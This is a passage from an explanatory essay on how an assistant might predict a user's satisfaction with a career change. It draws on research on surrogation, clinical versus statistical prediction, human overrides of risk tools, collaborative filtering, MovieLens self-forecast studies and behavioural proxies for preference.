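If she copies one stranger's rating, her error is the difference between that rating and her own. Each rating has variance *s*² around the average, and the variances add, so the mean squared error is 2*s*². If she uses the mean of *n* strangers' ratings, the variance of that mean is only *s*²/*n*, but her own rating still has variance *s*², so the mean squared error is *s*²(1 + 1/*n*).

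Her own forecast has a different kind of error. If it is too high or too low by *b* on average and also has random noise of variance *e*², its mean squared error is *b*² + *e*².

On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 100, with invented values of *b* = 12 and *e* = 15, Marta's own forecast has a mean squared error of 144 + 225 = 369. The table compares this error with that of strangers' reports when people differ moderately (*s* = 14) and when they differ a lot (*s* = 25).

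| Prediction | Formula | *s* = 14 | *s* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | *b*² + *e*² | 369 | 369 |
| One stranger | 2*s*² | 392 | 1,250 |
| Mean of two strangers | 1.5*s*² | 294 | 938 |
| Mean of ten strangers | 1.1*s*² | 216 | 688 |
| Mean of 1,000 strangers | 1.001*s*² | 196 | 626 |

When people differ moderately, one stranger's report predicts slightly worse than Marta does, two predict better, and ten cut her error by about 40%. When people differ a lot, Marta predicts better than even a thousand reports, because averaging more of them doesn't remove the difference between her and the average person. Ten reports predict better than she does only if *s* is below about 18.

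When predicting how one person will feel, using reports from a thousand strangers instead of ten lowers the error by only about 9%. Walsh and Ayton's participants were making this kind of prediction, so they had less reason than it seems to care about sample size.

Gilbert's team stated the same condition in words, in a passage that Bownds quotes: surrogation is better when people differ little and imagine the event badly, and worse when they differ a lot and imagine it well. They add that there is no way to know which case is more typical of everyday life. Their speed dates must have been an extreme case of the first kind. If the women had copied the stranger's rating, halving the error would require *s* to be only a little over a third of their typical error with the profile.

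Fujisaki and colleagues' ratings give some idea of how much people differ. One stranger's mean squared error is 2*s*², so an error of about 870 for songs implies an *s* of about 21, and an error of about 1,360 for paintings implies an *s* of about 26. With differences that large, ten strangers would predict less accurately than the invented forecast in the table. Whether they would predict less accurately than real forecasts depends on how well people predict their own reactions, which this experiment didn't measure.

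*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) does measure it, for films. Members of the film-rating site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films they hadn't yet seen. Their guesses were closer to their later ratings than the predictions of the site's own recommender or of three others that the researchers trained, all of which use other members' ratings. The members and the three trained recommenders were statistically indistinguishable at ranking films. People who have rated many films probably have a good idea of what they like, which would keep *b* and *e* small, while tastes in film vary widely. Gilbert's team expected surrogation to lose under those conditions.

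If Marta is choosing between reporting and communications work, she also needs to rank options, and the strangers' advantage can almost disappear. Suppose she overestimates her satisfaction with both jobs by the same 12 points. The bias cancels when she compares them, so the mean squared error of her predicted difference is 2*e*² = 450. If ten strangers rate each job, and how much someone likes one job reveals nothing about how much they would like the other, the mean squared error of the difference between the strangers' averages is 2.2*s*², or about 431 when *s* = 14. For a single job, the strangers' error was 216 and hers was 369. The strangers' advantage grows if some people are easier to please than others, because part of Marta's difference from the average then cancels too. It also grows if her bias favours one of the jobs.

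The formulas assume that the reports have no systematic error. Any such error adds its square to the total, however many people report. Gilbert told Harvard Magazine that a surrogate's experience has to be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were. A working journalist is therefore a better informant than someone who left journalism ten years ago. But asking only people who stayed creates a selection effect, since those who hated the job may have left.

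Marta's assistant has enough ratings, but it also needs to know how widely they spread around the average of 5.9. If most former copywriters rated reporting between 5 and 7, the average is a good first guess for someone like her. If about half gave it 9 and the rest gave it 3, hardly anyone had an average experience, and the assistant should find out what separates the two groups. The error in Marta's own forecast is harder to estimate because the records don't include what earlier job changers expected. Without that estimate, the assistant can't work out whether her forecast or the former copywriters' ratings are more accurate for her, or how much weight to give each if it combines them.

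## Statistical rules against expert judgement

Suppose a careers counsellor has Marta's CV, her answers to a questionnaire and the records of former copywriters. The counsellor could read everything and judge how satisfied Marta would be as a reporter, which psychologists call *clinical prediction*. Or the counsellor could enter the same facts into a formula that adds or subtracts a set number of points for each one. This is *mechanical prediction*, and its defining feature is that the same facts always produce the same answer.

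In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people and formulas were used to predict the same outcomes. The formula did at least as well as the people in every one, even though many of the formulas could have been better. In one study, counsellors who had interviewed new university students predicted their grades no better than a formula that used only their rank at school and an aptitude test score.

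Meehl was comparing ways of combining information, and a formula can include information that only a person could collect. For example, it can include an interviewer's impression or Marta's own forecast, once someone has written it down as a number.

### Why a formula can do better with the same facts

A counsellor may draw different conclusions from the same file on different days. Counsellors may also give some facts the wrong weight, perhaps because they remember a striking remark in an interview longer than a test score. They have little chance to correct such errors because they seldom hear how a client's job turned out. Someone fitting a formula has the outcomes of many people and can calculate which weights would have best predicted those outcomes.

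*Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* describes these parts of a judgement using the *lens model*, in which people judge something they can't observe directly from cues such as symptoms and test scores. In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker put the model into an equation:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between a judge's predictions and what happens. The other terms are also correlations:

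- *R*ₑ is how well the best-weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcome.
- *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum of the same facts reproduces the judge's predictions. It is low if the judge is inconsistent.
- *G* is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
- *C* is how well the rest of the judge's opinion, which the weighted sum doesn't explain, predicts the rest of the outcome. It is above zero if, for example, the judge makes good use of a fact that nobody recorded.

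With invented values of *R*ₑ = 0.6, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *G* = 0.9, a counsellor with no extra knowledge has an accuracy of 0.43, while a formula with the best weights has an accuracy of 0.6. If the counsellor also knows something useful that the formula omits, so that *C* is 0.2, the counsellor's accuracy rises to 0.53, which is still lower than the formula's. The counsellor does better only if *C* is above 0.35. A person can therefore have relevant private knowledge and still predict worse than a formula without it, because inconsistency and poor weights reduce accuracy more than the knowledge increases it.

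The 0.6 depends on the weights being right for new people too. A formula fitted to a few dozen former copywriters would partly reflect their quirks, so it would do worse on the next few dozen.

### The record since 1954

In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 English-language studies that predicted health or human behaviour and reported results for at least one human and one mechanical prediction. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Meehl put the clinicians' share even lower, at no more than 5%, in a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical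 versus Statistical Prediction*.

Clinicians did especially badly compared with statistical rules when the available information included interviews. This counts against the idea that a good conversation with Marta would be enough to predict better than the records.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners, in 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous of these, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. For violent or criminal behaviour, the advantage was 17%. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements. Risk assessment tools predicted violent offences, sexual offences and offending in general better than people using unaided judgement, and the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for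 weaknesses in the studies.

Machine learning doesn't always predict much better than experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists and a machine-learning model predicted which adolescents would stop injuring themselves after an online treatment. The model was right 67% of the time and the therapists 63%, which the researchers considered comparable and too low for clinical use. Therapists were no more accurate when they felt confident, so their confidence would not have helped in deciding when to believe them instead of the model. Their accuracy also didn't improve over the trial.

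The results are least favourable to formulas in medical diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), reviewed 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. They compared the proportion of patients that rules and clinicians each cleared of disease, and how many of those patients had it after all. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and clinicians missed diagnoses at similar rates, and in nine of those the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed fewer diagnoses in two comparisons and more in eight. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients in the same comparison.

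Sanders and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to each method's threshold for suspecting disease. A rule that sends almost everyone for a scan will miss few blood clots but avoid few scans, while a doctor might accept a slightly higher risk of missing one to spare patients the test. Neither is simply more accurate, and the better choice depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

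The review included only rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to build them, which is a harder test for a rule. Many of the doctors had also recorded their observations on structured forms, which may have improved their diagnoses. However, 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem was that whoever settled the final diagnosis already knew what the rule or the doctor had predicted. In most of the studies that applied a rule to the data afterwards, it was also unclear whether the researchers already knew the diagnosis. Knowing it would tend to favour the rules.

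A different problem with the ankle studies was that doctors knew every patient would have an X-ray, so they risked nothing by saying an ankle wasn't broken. In two of the three studies, they cleared more patients than the rules did. But in a randomised trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, doctors making their own decisions X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rules. Experts can judge quite differently in a study than when a mistake has consequences.

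The comparisons suggest that an expert judging the same facts usually can't do much better than a properly tested formula, and often does worse. The difference varies a lot by subject, so there is no reason to expect a formula to have a 10% advantage in predicting job satisfaction.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have affected its weights, but we can be sure that he has one and almost sure that it will keep him at home.

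Few facts are as decisive as that. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and a person reverses some of them. If *o* is the share of predictions they reverse and *w* is the proportion of those that were wrong, then

change in accuracy = *o* × (2*w* − 1)

A person who overrides a formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the predictions they reverse were wrong. If the formula is right 80% of the time and someone reverses a tenth of its predictions at random, only 20% of the reversed predictions will have been wrong, and accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To raise accuracy to 82% by reversing the same number, they would need to choose cases in which the formula is wrong 60% of the time, three times its usual rate.

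Criminal justice provides the most evidence on whether people can do this. US probation officers use a tool that scores people on 15 risk factors and assigns them to one of four risk levels, which officers can override. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 cases. Officers had changed the risk level in 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. The paper measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police arrested again within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

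| Reason for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The discretionary overrides are closest to Meehl's case. The policy on sex offences moved nearly everyone it covered to the highest level, so the officers weren't responding to anything unusual about the person. The most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, which the tool already counts, so an officer who raises someone's level for that reason is counting it twice.

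Overrides may not have harmed accuracy as much as the table suggests. A higher risk level means closer supervision, and if supervision prevented some arrests, a correct override would look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But both rates describe the same people after the same supervision, so they would match even if the supervision had prevented many arrests.

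Other studies have found similar declines. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Among people whose risk level an assessor changed, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges, who see an algorithm's recommendation and then decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. The researchers therefore used the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. They estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, keeping each judge's release rate the same.

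The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other tenth, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as the rest and disagreed with it about as often. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to factors the algorithm left out, such as mental health and financial resources. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime while on bail.

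Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overruled hiring recommendations made worse hires.

An assistant can decide whether something Marta says is a broken leg by asking how many of the people in the records could have said the same. Suppose she mentions that the editor of her local paper has promised her a job if she can start in May. Few of the former copywriters had an offer before they applied, so the one-in-thirty hiring rate is no longer a good guide to her chances. If she says she has always been curious about people, most of those who became reporters could probably have said that too, and their average rating of 5.9 already reflects it. The editor's promise gives little reason to adjust the 5.9, since it makes her more likely to get the job but not to enjoy it.

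### When users judge themselves

The experts in these studies were predicting what would happen to somebody else, whereas Marta is predicting her own reaction and knows things about herself that a counsellor wouldn't learn in an hour's interview. *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* applies this argument to psychiatric patients, who have a lifetime of information about how they think and behave in different situations. The psychologist Jennifer Skeem and her colleagues compared patients' predictions of their own violence with brief risk assessment tools. According to Psychiatric News (2013), they concluded that asking patients could improve routine assessments. In an English study of people whom hospitals had referred to psychiatric teams after self-harm, patients' and clinicians' evaluations both did better than standard risk scales.

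A study of unemployed people is closer to Marta's situation. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three estimates of how likely people who had recently lost their jobs were to find work within six months. One came from the job seekers themselves, one from the caseworkers handling their claims, and one from a machine-learning model trained on administrative records. The job seekers' answers sometimes contained information missing from the model's predictions, as did the caseworkers' answers to a lesser extent.

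This part of Meehl's result carries over least well to users, because his comparison is most telling when the person and the formula have the same facts, and a user nearly always has more. In Tucker's equation, Marta's *C* could be much higher than a counsellor's. The job seekers also had some control over the outcome they were predicting, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis can't change which disease the patient has. Someone who plans to apply for ten jobs a week can take that into account in their prediction.

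But people can have private information and use it badly. The bail judges had plenty, and most of them predicted worse when they relied on it. Marta may also lack the feedback that would teach her which facts about herself matter. She has chosen hundreds of films and could have learned from her mistakes. Such feedback may be partly why members of MovieLens predicted their own ratings better than recommenders did. But she has never changed careers, so she is like a counsellor who meets a single client and hears the result two years later.

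Marta also has a say in what counts as success, which a clinician does not. A patient either relapses or doesn't, whatever the doctor thinks. If Marta cares most about covering council meetings, a formula that predicts salary could be very accurate and still be no use to her. But choosing the standard doesn't make her forecast more accurate. If she decides that enjoying the work is what matters, she can still be wrong about whether she'll enjoy it.

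The disagreement over diagnostic rules applies here too. An assistant that warns Marta away from every risky career will keep her out of some good jobs as well as some bad ones. If she would rather try reporting and hate it than always wonder about it, she should accept a lower chance of success than someone with three children and a mortgage. The records can help estimate the chance of each mistake, but Marta has to say how much each would matter to her.

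Researchers had also fitted many of the formulas in these studies to the outcome in question and checked them against what happened. Marta's assistant has no such formula. Its average rating of 5.9 is the same prediction for every former copywriter, and nobody has tested how accurate it is for people with Marta's reasons for leaving.

Kuikka's *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* used population registers from Finland and found that machine-learning models predicted wrongly for most of the unemployed. The models' overall accuracy depended mainly on people who had jobs. If 95 people in 100 are in work, predicting work for everyone is right 95% of the time but wrong for every unemployed person. An assistant therefore needs to know how accurate a formula is for people in Marta's position.

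An AI assistant that reads Marta's messages, skims a few thousand records and writes a paragraph about her prospects is making a clinical prediction, even though it is a computer program. It may weigh the same facts differently if she rewords her question or mentions them in another order. The evidence for mechanical prediction would apply only if the assistant put the facts into a fixed formula, with weights that somebody had tested against people's later satisfaction.

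Meehl's point about consistency holds up best, because it applies no matter who is judging or what they know. If Marta gives her interest in reporting a 9 on a Friday evening after a dreadful meeting and a 6 the following Tuesday, at least some of the difference probably has nothing to do with reporting. An assistant could ask her to rate it on several days and use the average. It could also ask about each part of the job separately before asking for an overall rating, so that one attractive feature doesn't decide the answer. Both methods would make her forecast more consistent without replacing her judgement with anyone else's.

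## Predicting from similar users

Marta's assistant predicts 5.9 for every former copywriter, whether they left marketing because they were tired of slide decks or because they wanted to work outdoors. Collaborative filtering uses the same kind of records but gives some people's ratings more weight than others', so two people can get different predictions for the same job. In the early 1990s it became the main way for online services to personalise what they show, according to Wang and colleagues. The method assumes that someone who has often agreed with you is more likely to share your opinion of something new than a person picked at random, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) state in *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering*.

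### A prediction worked by hand

The method starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Suppose Marta and three former copywriters have rated four kinds of work they did in marketing, and the other three have since become reporters and rated that too. (The ratings are invented.)

| | Interviewing | Slide decks | Research | Events | Average of the four | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
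| Marta | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | ? |
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Carl | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

MIT News describes two steps: score the other users by how closely their ratings match yours, then average their ratings of the new item, weighted by those scores. A common score is the correlation between two people's ratings. To calculate it, subtract each person's average from their ratings, which leaves Marta with +3, −3, +1 and −1, and Ana with +3, −3, −1 and +1. Multiply the pairs and add them up, then divide by a number that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

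correlation = sum of (Marta's difference × Ana's difference) / √(sum of Marta's squared differences × sum of Ana's squared differences)

For Ana this is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / √(20 × 20) = 0.8. The same formula gives 0.4 for Ben and −0.8 for Carl, who likes what Marta dislikes.

Next, choose the *neighbours*, the people whose ratings will count. Taking the two with the highest correlations leaves Ana and Ben. Ana rated reporting 3 points above her usual level and Ben rated it exactly at his, so the prediction is

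Marta's average + weighted average of the neighbours' differences = 6 + (0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 8

The plain average of the three reporters' ratings is 6. The prediction is higher partly because it leaves out Carl and partly because Ana rates harshly, so an 8 from her means more than an 8 from Ben.

Four shared ratings are far too few to trust. With only two, the correlation is always 1 or −1 (unless someone gave both items the same rating), so a stranger can match Marta perfectly by chance. The usual remedy is to shrink scores based on few ratings. One of the recommenders in *You Know What You Will Like* multiplies each score by *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of ratings used to calculate it. If Marta's assistant did the same, a perfect match on two ratings would count for 1 × 2/12 = 0.17, less than Ana's 0.8 × 4/14 = 0.23. The number of shared ratings needed to find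 people who really are similar depends partly on how unusual the user is.

That recommender can also compare columns (kinds of work) instead of rows (users). It would then predict Marta's opinion of reporting from her own ratings of the kinds of work that people who like reporting also tend to rate highly. Amazon used this version to handle millions of products.

*Matrix factorisation*, which became popular through a public competition run by Netflix, skips the choice of neighbours. It describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers and predicts

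rating = *μ* + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *b*ᵢ is how far the item is above or below average. The last term multiplies the first number in the user's list *p*ᵤ by the first in the item's list *q*ᵢ, does the same for each later pair, and adds the results. If *μ* is 6, Marta's *b*ᵤ is 0.3, reporting's *b*ᵢ is −0.1, and their lists are (1.2, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.4), the prediction is 6 + 0.3 − 0.1 + (1.2 − 0.2) = 7.2. A computer finds the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, without anyone deciding beforehand what the numbers in the lists stand for. Large values are penalized so that the model doesn't fit every quirk in the ratings.

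The lists improve predictions modestly. *You Know What You Will Like* reports a test on 20,000 film ratings. Predictions based only on the user's and the film's average ratings had a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.84 stars, and adding lists of 64 numbers reduced it to 0.76.

### A user with no history

Marta has rated nothing, so the assistant can't calculate her correlation with anyone. In matrix factorisation, her *b*ᵤ and every number in her list are zero, so the formula reduces to *μ* + *b*ᵢ = 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. Any new user would get this same prediction, which is the average that collaborative filtering was supposed to improve on.

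Recommender services usually deal with this by asking newcomers to rate a few items, sometimes choosing those whose ratings would be most informative. This can work quickly for films. Of the 551 predictions in *You Know What You Will Like*, 172 were for members whose first ratings came after the latest monthly update of the models. These members had typically entered about 100 ratings by the time the predictions were made. Using every member's latest ratings raised the correlation of matrix factorisation's predictions with members' later ratings from 0.42 to 0.54.

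Marta can't rate 100 careers, because she has had one. For choices that people make only a few times in their lives, almost everyone has as few ratings to offer as a new user. An assistant could ask her about kinds of work instead, as in the table, but it would need the same answers from the former copywriters, and employment records rarely include those. It would also have to assume that whether she enjoys interviewing customers helps predict whether she would enjoy interviewing grieving families.

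### Better than a spouse at picking jokes

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes someone would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. The researchers chose this task because it gives people many advantages. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to Gerdeman's *It's No Joke*.

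People were nevertheless reluctant to rely on them, partly because they thought they could understand how another person arrives at a recommendation. Yeomans and colleagues conclude that a recommender must be accurate and that people must also understand it. The neighbour method is easier to explain than a list of 64 unnamed numbers, because an assistant could tell Marta that the prediction comes from two people who also loved interviewing, one of whom also hated slide decks.

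*You Know What You Will Like* cites an earlier study with a similar result for films. Active MovieLens members looked at another member's ratings and predicted how that member would rate other films. Collaborative filtering was more accurate on average, but some people beat it. *Recommendation as Generalization* notes that this could happen when the member whose ratings they were predicting had unusual tastes.

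In both studies, people were predicting someone else's reaction. A recommender that predicts a woman's reactions to jokes better than her husband does may still predict them less well than she would. Jokes are a poor way to test this, because anyone who knows enough about a joke to predict their own reaction has more or less heard it.

### Against the user's own forecast

People can form an expectation of a film from very little information. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment in 2021 with 1,006 members of MovieLens, a site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each member, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site's recommender ranked highest and split them at random into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from the first group and also asked members about some of them. It asked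 about films from the second group without recommending them, and did neither with the third. Members saw only a film's title and poster when they were asked how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were.

The experiment tested how recommendations affect people, not whether members or the recommender predicted ratings better. In 402 cases where members later rated the film, their expectations were right on average. Members also had some idea of when they might be wrong. The most certain were off by about 0.3 stars and the least certain by about 0.9.

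Recommending a film did not, on average, bring members' expectations closer to the site's prediction. It did when they had been unsure, but even for the least certain the shift was only about 0.05 stars. The effect on behaviour was much larger. Members watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about. Asking about a film added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. Recommendations also raised the share of films whose details members looked up from 1.2% to 5.7%, and members who looked ended up about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. (They had chosen to look, so reading the details may not account for the whole shift.)

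Recommendations probably change expectations more than the experiment showed, because researchers couldn't ask people again about a film once they had watched it. Still, an assistant that keeps suggesting communications jobs might get Marta to apply for one without greatly changing how satisfied she expects to be.

Newer data from the same site make the missing comparison possible. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a row of eight films that the homepage began showing members in March 2023. Four came from the hundred that the recommender ranked highest for that member, three from a broad mix and one from recent releases. Members who hadn't seen a film could say how they expected to rate it. They left 98.8% of the 3 million prompts unanswered.

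The comparison in *You Know What You Will Like* uses the 551 guesses that members followed with a rating at least a day later. The researchers trained their own three recommenders on up to 33 million ratings. The "combined model" in the table uses all the other recommenders' predictions together with facts about the film and the member.

| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
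|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

For comparison, when members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, their two ratings correlated at 0.86. A forecast could in principle do better, because a single rating from years earlier is an imprecise measure of a person's taste.

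The members clearly lead in the first two columns. The last column matters more for choosing between options, but it is based on only 77 members who later gave at least two films different ratings. In that column, the differences between the members and the three trained recommenders are small enough to be due to chance. MovieLens's own predictions ordered films less well than the films' average ratings did, probably because most of these films came from its top hundred, which it scored almost identically.

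Part of what people know about a film never gets into the ratings. They may have found the trailer dull, or have a friend who loved the film. The researchers tested this by taking both the guesses and the later ratings and subtracting what the member's and the film's averages would predict. What remained of the guesses still had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained of the ratings, compared with at most 0.47 for the recommenders. So members weren't just relying on a film's reputation or on knowing how generously they rate.

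The sample is selective, because only about 2% of the guesses led to a rating that counted and people mostly watched what they expected to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars and 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. When the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like all the guesses about reasonably well-known films, the members' lead grew slightly. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons why people rated some films and not others.

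A guess might also influence the rating that follows it, since people may like to be consistent. The researchers checked this using 238 cases in which a member had rated a film and then, at least a month later, told the site they hadn't seen it. The guess couldn't have influenced the earlier rating, and the two had a correlation of 0.67. However, some members may have partly remembered the film, which could have influenced their guess.

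In those cases the recommenders did as well as the members or slightly better, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.73. The films were mostly old and widely rated, and the members had typically rated nearly 2,000 others. For the third of films in the main sample with the fewest ratings, the members did far better than matrix factorisation, 0.65 against 0.41. Longer waits also favoured the recommenders. When at least 90 days passed between guess and rating, matrix factorisation put 66% of pairs in the right order and the members 56%, but that comparison covers only 27 people.

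Some features of a career change favour Marta's own forecast, and others favour the data on similar users. She has no rating history, and the records cover a few thousand people instead of hundreds of thousands. Recommenders did worst against people's own guesses under those conditions. But she is forecasting two years ahead, without the practice that film fans have had. The film results are good evidence against assuming that data on similar users will beat a person's own forecast, but they don't show that Marta's forecast is good.

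### Language models that borrow from other users

Older recommenders need numerical ratings. A language model can also use what people write to look for similar users. This would suit an assistant, because most of its information about Marta is in her messages.

In the simplest approach, a language model suggests items and a conventional filter checks them. In Yang and colleagues' system, a language model suggests ten films, a separate program predicts how the user would rate each one, and the language model revises its list. In one example, the user had already rated some of the suggestions, and those ratings averaged 3.6 stars in the first list and 4.6 in the revised list. But the revised list also included "The Terminator (1984): The Winter Soldier (2014)", a jumble of two films, and the program predicted that the user would give it four stars. The language model was small and is now old,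 but the problem with the checking program is more general. It will predict a rating for any title, so a high predicted rating is no evidence that the item exists. Marta's assistant should check that a vacancy is real before telling her how much she would like it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict the Next Question?*, measured how much other users' data add to a user's own when predicting what that user will ask next. Their system, CFQP, turns each user's profile and past conversations into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and finds the users whose lists are closest. A language model then predicts the next question from the user's recent conversation, a running record of their interests, and summaries and typical questions from those other users.

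The researchers tested it on legal consultations and on Chinese conversations about several everyday topics. When the model had to pick the user's real next question from a set of candidates, adding data from similar users raised its accuracy from 68% to 93% on the legal conversations and from 28% to 50% on the others. With that data but without the record of the user's own interests, its accuracy was 66% and 34%, so neither source could replace the other.

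Those gains look large partly because of the test. The wrong candidates were questions drawn at random, and some had nothing to do with the conversation. When the model wrote the next question itself, another language model scored the results from 0 to 1. Adding similar users raised that score from 0.36 to 0.45 on the legal conversations, but only from 0.235 to 0.263 on the others. Fu and colleagues also expect the benefit to be smaller for users with little history. Even an accurate prediction of Marta's next question doesn't show which answer would serve her.

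People can be alike in one respect and quite different in another, which a single similarity score hides. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares users one trait at a time to help a language model write as a particular user would, for example in a product review. The system first groups users by their past writing and has a language model work out what distinguishes the groups, such as tone or values. It then summarises each user on each of these *facets*, labels how much evidence supports each summary, and looks for similar users on each facet, giving less weight to weakly supported summaries. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed other personalisation methods in several domains and with models of different sizes.

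An assistant that matched by facet could compare Marta separately with people who had the same career and with people who left it for the same reasons, and tell her if the two groups fared differently. It would still need data on job satisfaction to decide which similarity matters for it, but CoPersona was built to imitate how people write.

When a user's history has no evidence about some facet, the system infers the answer from people who resemble the user in other ways. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat missing evidence as something the records failed to capture, not as a sign that the user has no view. But if Marta has never mentioned evening work and most people like her dislike it, an assistant could start steering her away from reporting because of an opinion she has never expressed. The assistant can ask her, since they are already talking, whereas a film site's recommender has to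 guess because hardly anyone answers its questions.

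## What the outcome data measure

A recommender learns to predict whatever somebody recorded. MovieLens records how many stars people give a film after watching it, which is close to satisfaction, but few services have anything as good. A job board knows which advertisements people open, an AI company knows which answers they like, and an employment office knows who found work. An assistant trained on these records would get better at predicting clicks, approval or hiring, and Marta might be no more satisfied. Each kind of record leaves out something that matters to her:

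| Record | What it could show about Marta | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | She opened an advertisement for a reporter | Whether she wanted the job or was only curious |
| Immediate rating | She liked the assistant's advice | How the advice turned out |
| Later rating | How she judges the job after two years | How she would have judged another job |
| Life satisfaction | How she judges her life as a whole | How much the job has to do with it |
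| Objective result | She got the job, and what it pays | Whether she likes it |

### From behaviour back to preference

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always bought small bags as a compromise. The pantry's records show that Doritos never last long, so it orders bigger bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry predicts the owner's eating very well, but its designers wrongly assumed that people want whatever they eat.

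Kleinberg et al. call this an *inversion problem*. The designers care about a mental state, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour, so they have to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state. Similarly, a submarine's sonar measures how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences from clicks requires knowing when people click on things they don't want, and collecting more clicks doesn't provide that knowledge.

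An audit of Facebook described by Kleinberg et al. found that Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race (in the United States) or another religion (in India), even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Apparently, people's quick, automatic behaviour is a worse guide to what they want than their slower behaviour. If so, an application that took Marta a whole evening should count for much more than an advertisement she opened on the bus.

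Copying experts leads to the same problem. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, so a program trained on their diagnoses will learn some of these errors along with their expertise. An assistant trained on careers counsellors' recommendations would also pick up the counsellors' habits.

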